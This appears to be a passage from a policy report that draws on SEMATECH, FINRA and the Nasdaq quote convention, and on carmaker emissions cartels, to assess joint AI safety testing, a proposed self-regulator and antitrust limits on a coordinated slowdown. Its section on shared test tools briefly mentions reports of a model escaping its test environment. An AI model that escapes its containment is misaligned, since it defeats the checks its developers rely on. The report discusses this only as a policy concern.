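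Government funding is a simpler explanation. It doubled what each dollar of dues could buy, so a company could gain from SEMATECH even if its rivals contributed nothing beyond their dues. Competition from Japan is another explanation. It probably helped persuade the companies to start, but they were never fully united against Japanese firms. While they belonged to SEMATECH, AMD made a technology-sharing agreement with Sony, and Texas Instruments developed memory chips with Hitachi.

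Low exposure explains why cooperation was easier after 1989. It explains less about the first two years, when SEMATECH was still trying to develop whole manufacturing processes, so a norm of giving may have mattered more then. But Browning and colleagues studied only one consortium and did not compare it with one that had the money and a foreign rival but no early gifts. Their account of how cooperation began is plausible, but it cannot show that the norm was necessary. The norm also did not stop three members from leaving when they disliked the research programme.

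### Less duplication or less research?

Irwin and Klenow examined whether SEMATECH changed how much its members spent on research. They used accounts from 1970 to 1993 for 71 American companies classed as semiconductor firms, six of which were or had been members. They compared members with non-members, allowing for each company's age, its usual level of spending and industry conditions in each year.

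Membership reduced research spending, counting dues, by 1.0% to 1.8% of sales. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a reduction of 1.4% of sales came to about $300 million a year.

The government had partly hoped that the consortium would instead commit its members to more research of the kind that also benefits competitors, on which companies tend to spend too little. Irwin and Klenow thought their result better fitted a different explanation, in which members learned as much as before but stopped paying separately for the same work. They considered this efficient but saw no reason for the government to subsidise it, because companies would want to save money anyway.

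The same fall in spending could also mean that members were doing less research and relying on one another's work. Measuring their productivity would help to separate the two explanations, but the estimates were too imprecise to be useful. Members' profits rose relative to those of other companies by about 5% to 7% of sales. This was several times the saving on research, so something else was probably raising profits too. When Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 past and present members directly, only five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less by making research more efficient.

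The estimate itself is also doubtful. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. Two sets of results had the wrong labels, and one estimate, published as a reduction of 1.04 percentage points, should have been 0.01. Twelve of the 71 companies did not make or design semiconductors. With more companies and data up to 1998, Flamm and Wang still found signs that members had spent somewhat less, but their estimates varied widely.

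They also disputed the conclusion about subsidies. When two companies share the cost of early research, a later project that neither would have started alone can become worthwhile, so cooperation can lead to more research even if its only purpose is to avoid duplication. The spending figures alone are therefore not enough to judge whether SEMATECH deserved public money.

### When the federal money stopped

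The government originally expected to fund SEMATECH for five years, but nobody set criteria for ending the funding. Members wanted it to continue, and Congress extended it. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up its federal subsidy, which ended in fiscal 1996. According to Flamm and Wang, members then contributed more than they had before. They call this the only certain evidence about SEMATECH's value, since the companies had "actually run the experiment" of ending the subsidy.

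A rough calculation based on Irwin and Klenow's model shows why this was a demanding test. Suppose 14 members of equal size each pay 1% of their sales. With the government matching their dues, SEMATECH's budget equals 28% of one member's sales. If each dollar of that budget replaces *u* dollars of every member's own research, a member's total research spending falls by

(28*u* − 1)% of its sales.

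A fall of 1.4% implies that *u* is about 0.086. Without the government's half, the budget drops to 14% of one member's sales, and the member saves 14*u* − 1, or about 0.2% of its sales. Across the range of Irwin and Klenow's estimates, the saving runs from zero to 0.4%. If avoiding duplicate research had been the only benefit, several members might well have left when the subsidy ended.

Some members evidently thought they gained much more. By its own estimate, Intel saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, in return for about $17 million a year. That would explain why it was willing to keep paying.

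The common threat had also weakened by then, because the American industry had recovered. Irwin and Klenow doubt that SEMATECH caused most of the recovery, which coincided with a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and growing demand for processors rather than memory chips. SEMATECH continued even after losing two of the conditions that had helped create it.

The remaining companies' decision to continue does not show that they would have started without the subsidy. The least satisfied members had already left, and those that stayed had a working factory, common test methods and years of experience with one another, all partly paid for with public money. Their higher contributions may also have bought less research in total, because the government no longer matched them.

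SEMATECH also changed its membership to survive. It had turned away a Japanese-owned company in 1988, but in 1995, as the industry prepared to move to 300 mm wafers, it decided to work with foreign companies on the new technology. It reorganised as International SEMATECH in 1999. A few years later it had eight American members and five foreign ones, and depended on the foreign members for part of its income.

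SEMATECH's members supported it without public money for about a decade after the federal subsidy ended. This lasted until 2007, when the consortium moved its headquarters to Albany after New York State offered funding. In its 25th year, its members and partners still made about half of the world's chips, according to gasworld's *SEMATECH Celebrates 25 Years*, but the consortium was declining, and a state university absorbed it in 2015.

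### Sharing test tools without sharing models

In a similar division of work, frontier AI developers could jointly check the tools they use for safety evaluations, such as automatic graders and the sealed environments meant to contain AI agents, while each keeps its models to itself.

A joint team working on a grader might first agree on an acceptable error rate and collect several thousand answers that people had already marked. Each developer would then try the grader on private answers from its own models and report only which kinds of answer the grader had misread. In 2025, OpenAI learned from testing Claude that its grader missed polite refusals. A joint trial could have revealed the problem without giving OpenAI a list of Claude's failures.

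Test environments resemble a stepper even more closely, because several developers may buy them from the same supplier. The misconfigurations that ITPro traced to the testing firm Irregular affected Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the three had qualified Irregular's environments together, one company's discovery of a fault could have protected the other two. But reports that a model had escaped its test environment would still reveal something about the model's abilities.

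Test questions are harder to share than chip-making machines because they have to stay secret, whereas a stepper works just as well when every chip maker understands it. Developers could therefore share the testing software widely and leave the questions with an outside evaluator. They should not copy SEMATECH's head start for members, because a smaller developer that had to wait nine months for a better safety test would release less thoroughly tested models in the meantime.

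AI developers may also have a weaker commercial incentive to cooperate. A better stepper helps a company make more chips to sell, while a better safety test may give a developer a reason to delay a product. Developers would still save money by not each building the same tools, but SEMATECH's members may have kept paying mainly because their factories became more profitable.

SEMATECH also never had to decide whether a member's chips were safe to sell. An AI developer could run an excellent shared test, get a bad result and release the model anyway. Others could find this out only with access to the developer's records, which joint work on test tools does not provide.

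## Securities brokers and self-regulation backed by law

American securities brokers must open their records to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that its members pay for. Federal law makes FINRA responsible for supervising those members, and a firm that it expels generally loses the right to deal with the public. SAFA's planners modelled it on FINRA, but no similar law would support SAFA.

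### How FINRA got its powers

The Maloney Act of 1938 let dealers who traded shares outside the stock exchanges regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. They organised the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the following year. Membership was voluntary at first, but the law let members refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that stayed out had to trade on the same terms as the public. In 1983 Congress required nearly every firm that deals with the public to belong. The NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

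FINRA writes rules for brokers and examines every member at least once every four years, and riskier ones more often. It can demand documents and testimony, and a firm that refuses risks expulsion. According to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, FINRA enforces both federal securities law and its own rules, and can punish individual employees as well as firms. Members pay fees that depend on their income, staff and trading.

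The SEC must approve most of FINRA's new rules, hears brokers' appeals against penalties, and can discipline FINRA itself. In a report on the NASD, the SEC (1996) gave the usual reasons for leaving so much regulation to the industry: people who work in the industry understand it and can respond quickly, the government needs fewer staff, and members can adopt ethical standards stricter than the law. The SEC also acknowledged that self-regulation could favour the industry over investors.

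### Why compulsory membership stops free riding

In the earlier example of six firms that share incident reports, an honest firm earns 3 per round and one that keeps quiet earns 5. If the group can only cut the free rider off from its reports, it has to catch it within eight rounds (at d = 0.9). Now suppose that expulsion also costs a firm its whole business, worth another 50 per round. Honesty pays as long as

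53 ≥ 55(1 − d^k), or **d^k ≥ 2/55**, about 0.036.

The group can then take up to 31 rounds to find the free rider. A firm can't avoid the threat of expulsion by resigning, because it loses as much either way.

Fines can deal with smaller offences. If a firm gains 2 by keeping quiet and the regulator catches it a quarter of the time, a fine of 8 cancels the expected gain. Fines also avoid the main weakness of retaliation in a large group, which is that the other members have to stop cooperating to punish one firm.

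Compulsory membership therefore stops firms from staying outside while enjoying the benefits. It doesn't guarantee that the regulator will look for cheating among members, especially if most of them profit from it. In the 1990s the NASD had nearly all the legal powers described here and still failed to look for it.

### The missing odd eighths

The NASD owned Nasdaq, an electronic market where dealers posted the prices at which they would buy and sell each stock. Customers bought at the lowest selling price on the screen and sold at the highest buying price. The gap between these prices, called the inside spread, was a cost to customers and a source of profit for dealers. Dealers quoted most stocks in eighths of a dollar, so the gap could be as small as 12.5 cents.

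Christie and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple. They would quote $20, $20¼ or $20½, but not $20⅛ or $20⅜. The gap between the best buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, and a single odd-eighth quote could have halved that loss.

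The researchers compared these stocks with 100 similar ones on the New York and American exchanges, using data from 1991. Eisenbeiss (2002), in *Competition, Market Structure, and Market Imperfections*, reports that odd eighths made up more than 40% of the quotes on those exchanges and less than 16% on Nasdaq. The rare odd eighths that dealers posted in the 70 stocks lasted less than two minutes on average, while even eighths lasted 20 to 35 minutes.

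The SEC's investigators later worked out the dealers' rule. Dealers who kept their own buying and selling prices for a stock at least 75 cents apart moved both prices only in steps of a quarter-dollar. Before May 1994, more than 80% of American stocks on Nasdaq's main list fitted this pattern. Traders called the rule an "ethic" or a "tradition", and some had learned it from senior colleagues.

A Nasdaq dealer had much less to gain from offering better prices than a shop does from cutting its prices. Other dealers could match the best price on the screen and keep their own customers' orders, and many paid brokers to send them orders. A dealer who narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices therefore reduced every dealer's profit without attracting much new business. In the repeated game, the payoff from defecting while others cooperated (T) was barely above the payoff from mutual cooperation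 (R).

Dealers could also detect cheating easily, since each dealer's quotes were on the screen. They usually punished it with an angry telephone call, and sometimes refused to trade with the cheater. One trader told the SEC that such calls had worked on him when he was young because "I wanted to be accepted". Peer pressure among dealers kept prices high for customers, whereas among nuclear operators it helped maintain high standards.

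### Could so many rivals have colluded?

Some economists doubted that Nasdaq dealers were colluding. The average Nasdaq stock had eleven dealers and the busiest had 50 or more, which ought to make collusion difficult. The Financial Economists Roundtable was sceptical that dealers could sustain an effective arrangement. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* argued that preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer who matches the best quote, could explain the scarcity of odd-eighth quotes without collusion.

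Companies that moved their shares from Nasdaq to an exchange provided another test of whether dealers had colluded, but the results are disputed. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied 472 such moves and found that spreads fell more for stocks that dealers had quoted only in even eighths. Barclay was a consultant to investors who were suing the dealers. *Did NASDAQ Market Makers Successfully Collude to Increase Spreads?* examined 1,044 moves, found no support for collusion, and noted that a stock whose spread was already an eighth had little room to improve.

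The SEC had better evidence than any of these studies. Its staff listened to thousands of hours of recorded calls and questioned traders under oath. They also examined Instinet, a private trading system where the same dealers traded anonymously and used odd and even eighths almost equally for stocks they quoted only in even eighths on Nasdaq. Anonymity was one reason, but the SEC thought it mattered more that Instinet prices did not affect what dealers charged the public, so nobody had a reason to complain about those prices.

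Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department found that all the dealers had ever met and made a deal. Still, the calls are hard to reconcile with independent pricing, and the convention weakened quickly once outsiders noticed it. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that average spreads in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft fell by nearly half on 27 May 1994, just after newspapers reported the first study. The publicity may not be the only cause, because a senior NASD executive had urged dealers to narrow their spreads at a meeting three days earlier.

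### What the NASD knew

The NASD's Trading Committee had discussed the convention in June 1990. One member described the "ethic", and two others said a dealer who narrowed a spread would get phone calls. The committee decided this was an "internal" matter for a trade association to handle. In 1992 a senior executive wrote a memo that described the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who broke the convention. He recommended protecting those dealers. The memo reached the NASD's top managers, who did not investigate.

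When the study appeared two years later, the NASD's chief operating officer called it "irresponsible" and "slanderous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (1994). The NASD then paid for research to discredit the study. It habitually checked the likely results before commissioning an economist, and one contract let it block publication for $1,000.

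The dealers had a great deal of influence over their regulator, the NASD. Committees made up mostly of members decided whether to bring cases, judged them and chose which firms to admit. Dealers also dominated the committee that proposed trading rules. Because the NASD owned Nasdaq, it saw wide spreads mainly as a disadvantage in competing with the New York Stock Exchange for company listings. The SEC thought this helped explain why the NASD did not treat wide spreads as possible misconduct.

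The NASD acted energetically when the dealers wanted it to. The dealers disliked a group of small firms that traded heavily through a system for automatically executing small orders at the dealers' posted prices. The NASD listed a special telephone number for reporting violations of that system's rules and singled out some firms for examination. Its New York committee delayed membership applications from firms likely to trade this way and imposed restrictions that the NASD's own rules did not allow. In 1994 the small firms filed several thousand complaints that dealers had refused to honour their quotes, but another NASD committee dismissed most of them.

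These applicants had no alternative, because the law required them to join. Compulsory membership prevents free riding by giving the organisation power over every firm's ability to do business, and the largest members can use that power against smaller competitors. Aidan Gomez's complaint about a "cartel" of AI laboratories would be more serious if SAFA could decide who was allowed to sell a model.

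### Separating the regulator from the market

In August 1996 the SEC (1996) censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. In place of a fine, the NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and surveillance. The SEC ordered the NASD to use professional hearing officers, shield its staff from members' commercial interests and adopt objective standards for admission. An independent consultant would report on whether the NASD complied.

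The NASD had already begun to reorganise. One new subsidiary, NASD Regulation, took over enforcement, while another ran the Nasdaq market. People from outside the industry gained a majority on the parent's board and half the seats on each subsidiary's board. Member committees lost the power to decide whether staff could bring a case. The NASD (1996) called itself "a very different, and stronger, organization" than a year before.

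The SEC also made the old convention less profitable by changing market rules. From January 1997, Nasdaq's best displayed prices had to include dealers' orders on private networks such as Instinet (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003). A better price that a dealer offered on one of these networks could now improve the price ordinary customers received. Eisenbeiss found that spreads in the most heavily traded stocks narrowed after the new rules took effect.

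The SEC did not open its formal inquiry until the autumn of 1994, four years after the NASD's committee had discussed the problem. It accepted some responsibility for overseeing the market. Two business professors had started the process by using price records that outsiders could study. Nobody outside an AI developer has comparable records of when the developer found a fault and what it did next.

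### How well does the discipline work?

FINRA punishes brokers regularly, but it rarely expels a firm. These figures come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and surrendered profits ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Individuals barred from the industry | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |

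FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it expels about one in a thousand each year. This low rate could mean that the threat of expulsion works or that FINRA is lenient, and the totals don't show which. They also leave out cases that FINRA resolves informally. A drop in cases doesn't necessarily mean lighter punishment. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, found that actions fell by 22% in 2025 while fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

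In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru followed everyone registered as a financial adviser in the United States between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. Their new employers tended to employ more offenders already.

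The study probably counted some innocent people, because it included settlements with customers, and a firm may settle a weak claim to avoid legal costs. But false claims alone probably don't explain why the same people kept reappearing. The public could look up much of this history on FINRA's website, so disclosure was evidently not enough to keep customers or employers away. Since 2022, FINRA has been able to make firms with unusually bad records set money aside for future claims, which gives them a financial reason to be choosier about whom they hire.

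### What a private AI body could not do

FINRA does much the same work that SAFA's planners have in mind, but with powers that a private organisation would lack:

| | FINRA | A purely private AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Nearly every broker that deals with the public must belong | Each developer decides |
| Evidence | Members must hand over records and testify | Members provide what their contracts require |
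| Fines | FINRA can impose them, and a broker can appeal to the SEC | Members pay only if they agreed to in advance |
| Expulsion | The firm generally stops dealing with the public | The developer keeps selling its models |
| New rules | The SEC approves most of them | Members approve them |
| Funding | Compulsory fees | Dues that a member can escape by leaving |
| If the regulator fails | The SEC can censure it and order reforms | No public authority has to step in |

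A contract could partly make up for a lack of legal backing by requiring each developer to leave a deposit that it would forfeit for breaking the rules. But if a developer could gain $200 million by releasing a model before its tests were finished, and the organisation had a 50% chance of proving it, the deposit would have to be at least $400 million to deter this. Developers would be reluctant to put up that much while a competitor outside the scheme paid nothing, and the organisation could not force them to renew when the contract expired.

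Congress could make membership a condition of selling frontier models, as Hassabis's original plan would eventually have required. That raises a constitutional question about how much public power a private body may exercise. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper on this question by Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who argues that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of advanced AI. If he is right, a public supervisor of an AI self-regulator would need its own technical staff to tell whether the self-regulator was doing its job.

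*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulators but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. The NASD's history supports this argument, since its reforms came only after the SEC intervened. That history also suggests some precautions that SAFA's founders could take without waiting for Congress. They could keep members' employees out of decisions about whom to investigate, and publish the dates of each developer's tests, incidents and releases so that outsiders could look for patterns the members would prefer to ignore.

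## Carmakers' joint work on emissions and the limits set by competition law

Competition authorities have twice accused carmakers of discouraging one another from offering better pollution controls, much as the Nasdaq dealers did with prices. The first case was in the United States in 1969 and the second in Europe in 2021. In both, engineers from rival companies had been working together on cleaner exhaust, which is usually lawful and useful. Competition law also applies to AI developers that work together on safety, and in September 2026 four of them were facing a lawsuit over doing so.

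### Detroit's agreement on smog

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. In 1955 the companies had agreed to share their patents on this equipment without charging royalties, so none could get ahead of the others by inventing a better device. According to the government, they also agreed that none would install a new device before a set date.

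One such device sends the fumes that leak past an engine's pistons back into the engine to burn. The government alleged that in 1961 the companies agreed not to fit it outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have done so a year earlier and some were willing to.

The carmakers also allegedly tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. State law required these controls once the state had approved at least two devices, and in 1964 it approved four from outside suppliers. The carmakers then announced that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models.

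The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that is enforceable as a court order. The companies promised not to hold back one another's work on pollution controls. They also had to license the shared patents to anyone without royalties and stop exchanging confidential technical information about these controls.

The carmakers admitted nothing, and there was no public trial, which disappointed some members of Congress who had wanted one. The government therefore never proved that the companies had agreed on dates, or that cars would have been cleaner without the arrangement. The industry maintained that cooperation had sped up the work. But in 1964 the carmakers moved their date forward by a year as soon as somebody else had a device to sell, which suggests that cooperation had not sped it up. They may, however, have hurried simply because the law was about to apply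 to them.

### The diesel cartel

In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, fined the Volkswagen group about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler, which makes Mercedes cars, would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had told the Commission about the cartel. All the companies admitted taking part, in return for lower fines, so the facts are much less uncertain than in the American case.

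The companies had been discussing a system that sprays a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into diesel exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Using more of the fluid can clean the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the carmakers agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. They also exchanged information about how much fluid their cars would use on average.

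The Commission concluded that each company could then be confident that its rivals would not clean exhaust better than the law required, even though the technology allowed it. It did not accuse the companies of agreeing to cheat on emissions tests, which was the subject of the separate Volkswagen scandal.

EU law forbids agreements that restrict competition, and lists limits on technical development as an example. The Commission treated the carmakers' agreement as a restriction "by object", meaning one so clearly harmful that the authorities need not measure its effects. It had never before punished a cartel only for limiting technical development, without price fixing or customer sharing, so it cut the fines by 20%.

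The Commission also told the companies that it did not object to them standardising the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discussing quality standards for the fluid and jointly developing software to control the dose. A common filler neck benefits drivers because every pump fits every car, and it gives no carmaker a reason to clean its exhaust less thoroughly.

### Why sharing a test differs from agreeing on a ceiling

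An invented example shows the difference. Two carmakers each choose how thoroughly to clean their exhaust. Cleaning to level x costs a firm x² million euros. For each point by which a firm beats its rival, it takes €8 million of profit from the rival through extra sales. Raising x slightly costs 2x million euros per point, so each firm raises x until 2x = 8, which is level 4.

Now suppose the two firms share their test methods and lists of known faults, which cuts the cost of cleaning by a fifth, to 0.8x². Each firm then improves until 1.6x = 8, at level 5. If they instead agree to stop at the legal minimum of 2, neither has to go further to keep its customers.

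| | Level of cleaning | Each firm's spending (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| They compete and work separately | 4 | 16 |
| They compete and share tests | 5 | 20 |
| They agree to stop at the legal minimum | 2 | 4 |

In every row, both firms clean emissions equally well, so neither takes sales from the other. Sharing tests gives the public cleaner air, but the firms spend more because each uses the savings to try to outdo the other. Agreeing on a ceiling saves each firm €12 million a year compared with working separately. Engineers who meet to share tests therefore work for companies that would earn more if the engineers agreed on a ceiling.

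A ceiling can also be easier to sustain than an honest safety agreement. A firm that secretly goes to level 4 while its rival stays at 2 spends an extra €12 million and gains €16 million in sales, so it comes out only €4 million ahead. Once the rival responds, both go back to spending €16 million. In the repeated game, the ceiling holds as long as

**d^k ≥ 4/16**, or 0.25,

compared with 0.5 for the original safety agreement. At d = 0.9 it survives even if the rival takes 13 rounds to notice. The diesel carmakers discussed tank sizes in advance, which would have made cheating much quicker to spot.

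An agreement on dates has the same effect, because a company that cannot install a device before 1963 gains nothing by having it ready in 1962. This is true only if customers, or regulators with a choice of suppliers, reward the firm that does better. If nobody does, the firms will stop at the legal minimum even without an agreement.

### What the law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law on agreements between rivals, forbids those that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can answer that it also helped competition, for instance by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement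 would have achieved the same benefit.

Safety is a weaker defence in antitrust cases than one might expect. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good and only Congress can decide otherwise. One expert polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the decision arguably prevents the authorities from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. AI developers can defend a joint test on the grounds that it makes their products better, but they would find it much harder to defend a joint slowdown on the grounds that competition is dangerous.

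The National Cooperative Research Act, the 1984 law that reduced SEMATECH's legal risk, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Its definition of research includes experiments, testing and the exchange of research results, so the act should cover much of shared safety evaluation. If companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days, anyone who wins an antitrust case against them over the project can normally recover only the actual loss, instead of three times as much.

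Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards organisations in 2004. The 2004 extension does not protect the companies that take part in a standards organisation, so SAFA could perhaps register, but its founding companies would remain unprotected. The law also generally excludes agreements that restrict members' independent research, as a joint slowdown would. Holland & Knight therefore describe the law's protection as partial.

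In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on cooperation between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements they were unlikely to challenge, but they withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The withdrawal made lawyers' advice less certain, though it did not make any agreement illegal.

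EU law lets companies restrict competition if four conditions hold: the agreement improves products or technical progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction is indispensable, and enough competition remains. Under a 2023 regulation, joint research is presumed to meet these conditions if the rivals' combined market share is no more than 25% and the agreement contains none of the restrictions the regulation forbids. The leading AI developers together probably exceed that share, so they would have to show that their agreement meets the conditions. Felstead quotes the regulation's reasons for favouring joint research, which include "a quicker launch" of new products, so an agreement to slow development would need a different justification.

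The Commission's 2023 guidelines also accept some joint standards for environmental and social goals if, among other conditions, each company remains free to exceed the standard. The diesel carmakers' understanding would have failed that condition. The.condition is also a good rule for AI developers, even if an AI safety standard turns out not to qualify under the guidelines.

### Which AI safety practices are risky?

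Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes technical reports of threats, weaknesses and incidents from discussions of release dates, investment and the pace of development. The practices of AI developers can be sorted along similar lines:

| Practice | Legal risk | Reason | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results | Low | Customers can compare products, and each developer still decides alone what to do | Publish to everyone at once and leave out future plans |
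| Sharing vulnerabilities | Usually low | Each developer can make its own model safer | Leave out prices, customers and release dates |
| Setting common thresholds | Medium | A threshold can become a ceiling or keep competitors out | Let anyone exceed it, and give outsiders a vote |
| Agreeing to delay | High | The agreement directly limits what customers can buy | Have a law or regulator impose the delay |

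In their 2014 guidance on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, which supports the low rating for vulnerabilities. If a vulnerability report would also reveal how capable a new model is, an outside evaluator could pass on the vulnerability without naming the model.

Common thresholds are harder to judge because the details matter. A rule that models with a certain capability need certain safeguards leaves developers free to add more, whereas a rule that no developer will test for longer than 30 days would be close to the agreement on AdBlue tanks. Standards can also exclude competitors. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic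 pipe. The proposal to allow it lost by 394 to 390, and the Court let a jury's verdict against one of the steel companies stand.

Agreed delays may be lawful in narrow cases. If two developers are jointly testing a model, a promise not to release it until the results are in may be a necessary part of the test, and a court could then apply the rule of reason. A promise to train no larger model for a year would not be necessary to the test.

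The car cases are an imperfect guide to such a slowdown. The carmakers allegedly held back the cleaner cars the public wanted, while AI developers would hold back more powerful products to gain time for safety. That moral difference would matter a great deal to Congress, but it might matter very little to a judge who follows the engineers' case.

### The argument over a waiver

In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories, or at least to make them possible by granting a limited waiver for some discussions of safety. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google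 for several weeks, and cited airlines as a precedent for cooperation on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

Altman and Amodei may each be right, because they may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Altman was discussing common safety requirements, which existing law may well allow. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei as asking for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which is much riskier legally.

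Officials were mostly unsympathetic to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because together these could protect them from challengers. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that he was giving a personal opinion. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said genuine work on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

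Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, was more encouraging. On 17 September he said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI, and he offered to meet any frontier laboratory that wanted a meeting. Perfil reported in *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* that no laboratory had requested one. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

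The experts polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, mostly opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Such a letter would suit a shared test with written rules, but would help less with an agreed slowdown because the department would probably have to refuse. A letter also would not stop customers or state governments from suing.

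Only Congress can give firm protection against those suits. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a limited exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Claims Journal reported in September that the exemption had been added to an annual defence bill, but that no AI proposal was likely to pass before the end of the year. As described, the exemption would cover warnings between developers but not an agreement to slow down.

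The legal uncertainty makes cooperation harder to sustain as well as to start. Suppose legal risk lowers each firm's payoff by 1 per round while the arrangement lasts, including the payoff of a firm that is secretly cheating. With the original payoffs, R falls from 3 to 2 and T from 5 to 4, while P stays at 1. The threshold for d^k rises from 0.5 to 2/3, and at d = 0.9 the firms have to detect cheating within three rounds instead of six. Clear guidance on joint testing would remove much of this legal risk without permitting a slowdown.

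### The lawsuit against four developers

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow their progress, making the subscriptions less valuable.

The complaint relies heavily on the events of 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay within hours. It also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described intense pressure not to slow down alone and asked for government support for a global effort. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but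 not to a company deciding to do so on its own.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is that a company can praise an essay without promising to follow it. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that an antitrust complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, and that similar behaviour by rivals alone is not enough. American law also generally protects rivals that jointly ask the government to act, even if the resulting law would restrict competition. The companies can use that rule to defend the July statement and the parts of the essay that call for regulation.

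The subscribers would also have to show that an agreement made their service worse. Holland & Knight note that OpenAI had paused some training after the July breach at Hugging Face, and a company may do that for its own reasons. But the private talks that Lehane described could help the subscribers more than the public statements. If the case survives an early motion to dismiss, the subscribers could demand records of those talks, and developers might become more guarded in safety meetings even if they eventually win.

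The case has apparently not advanced far. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still described it as new on 8 November, and no important ruling seems to have followed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC has separately opened an investigation of several AI companies, but it concerns unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers.

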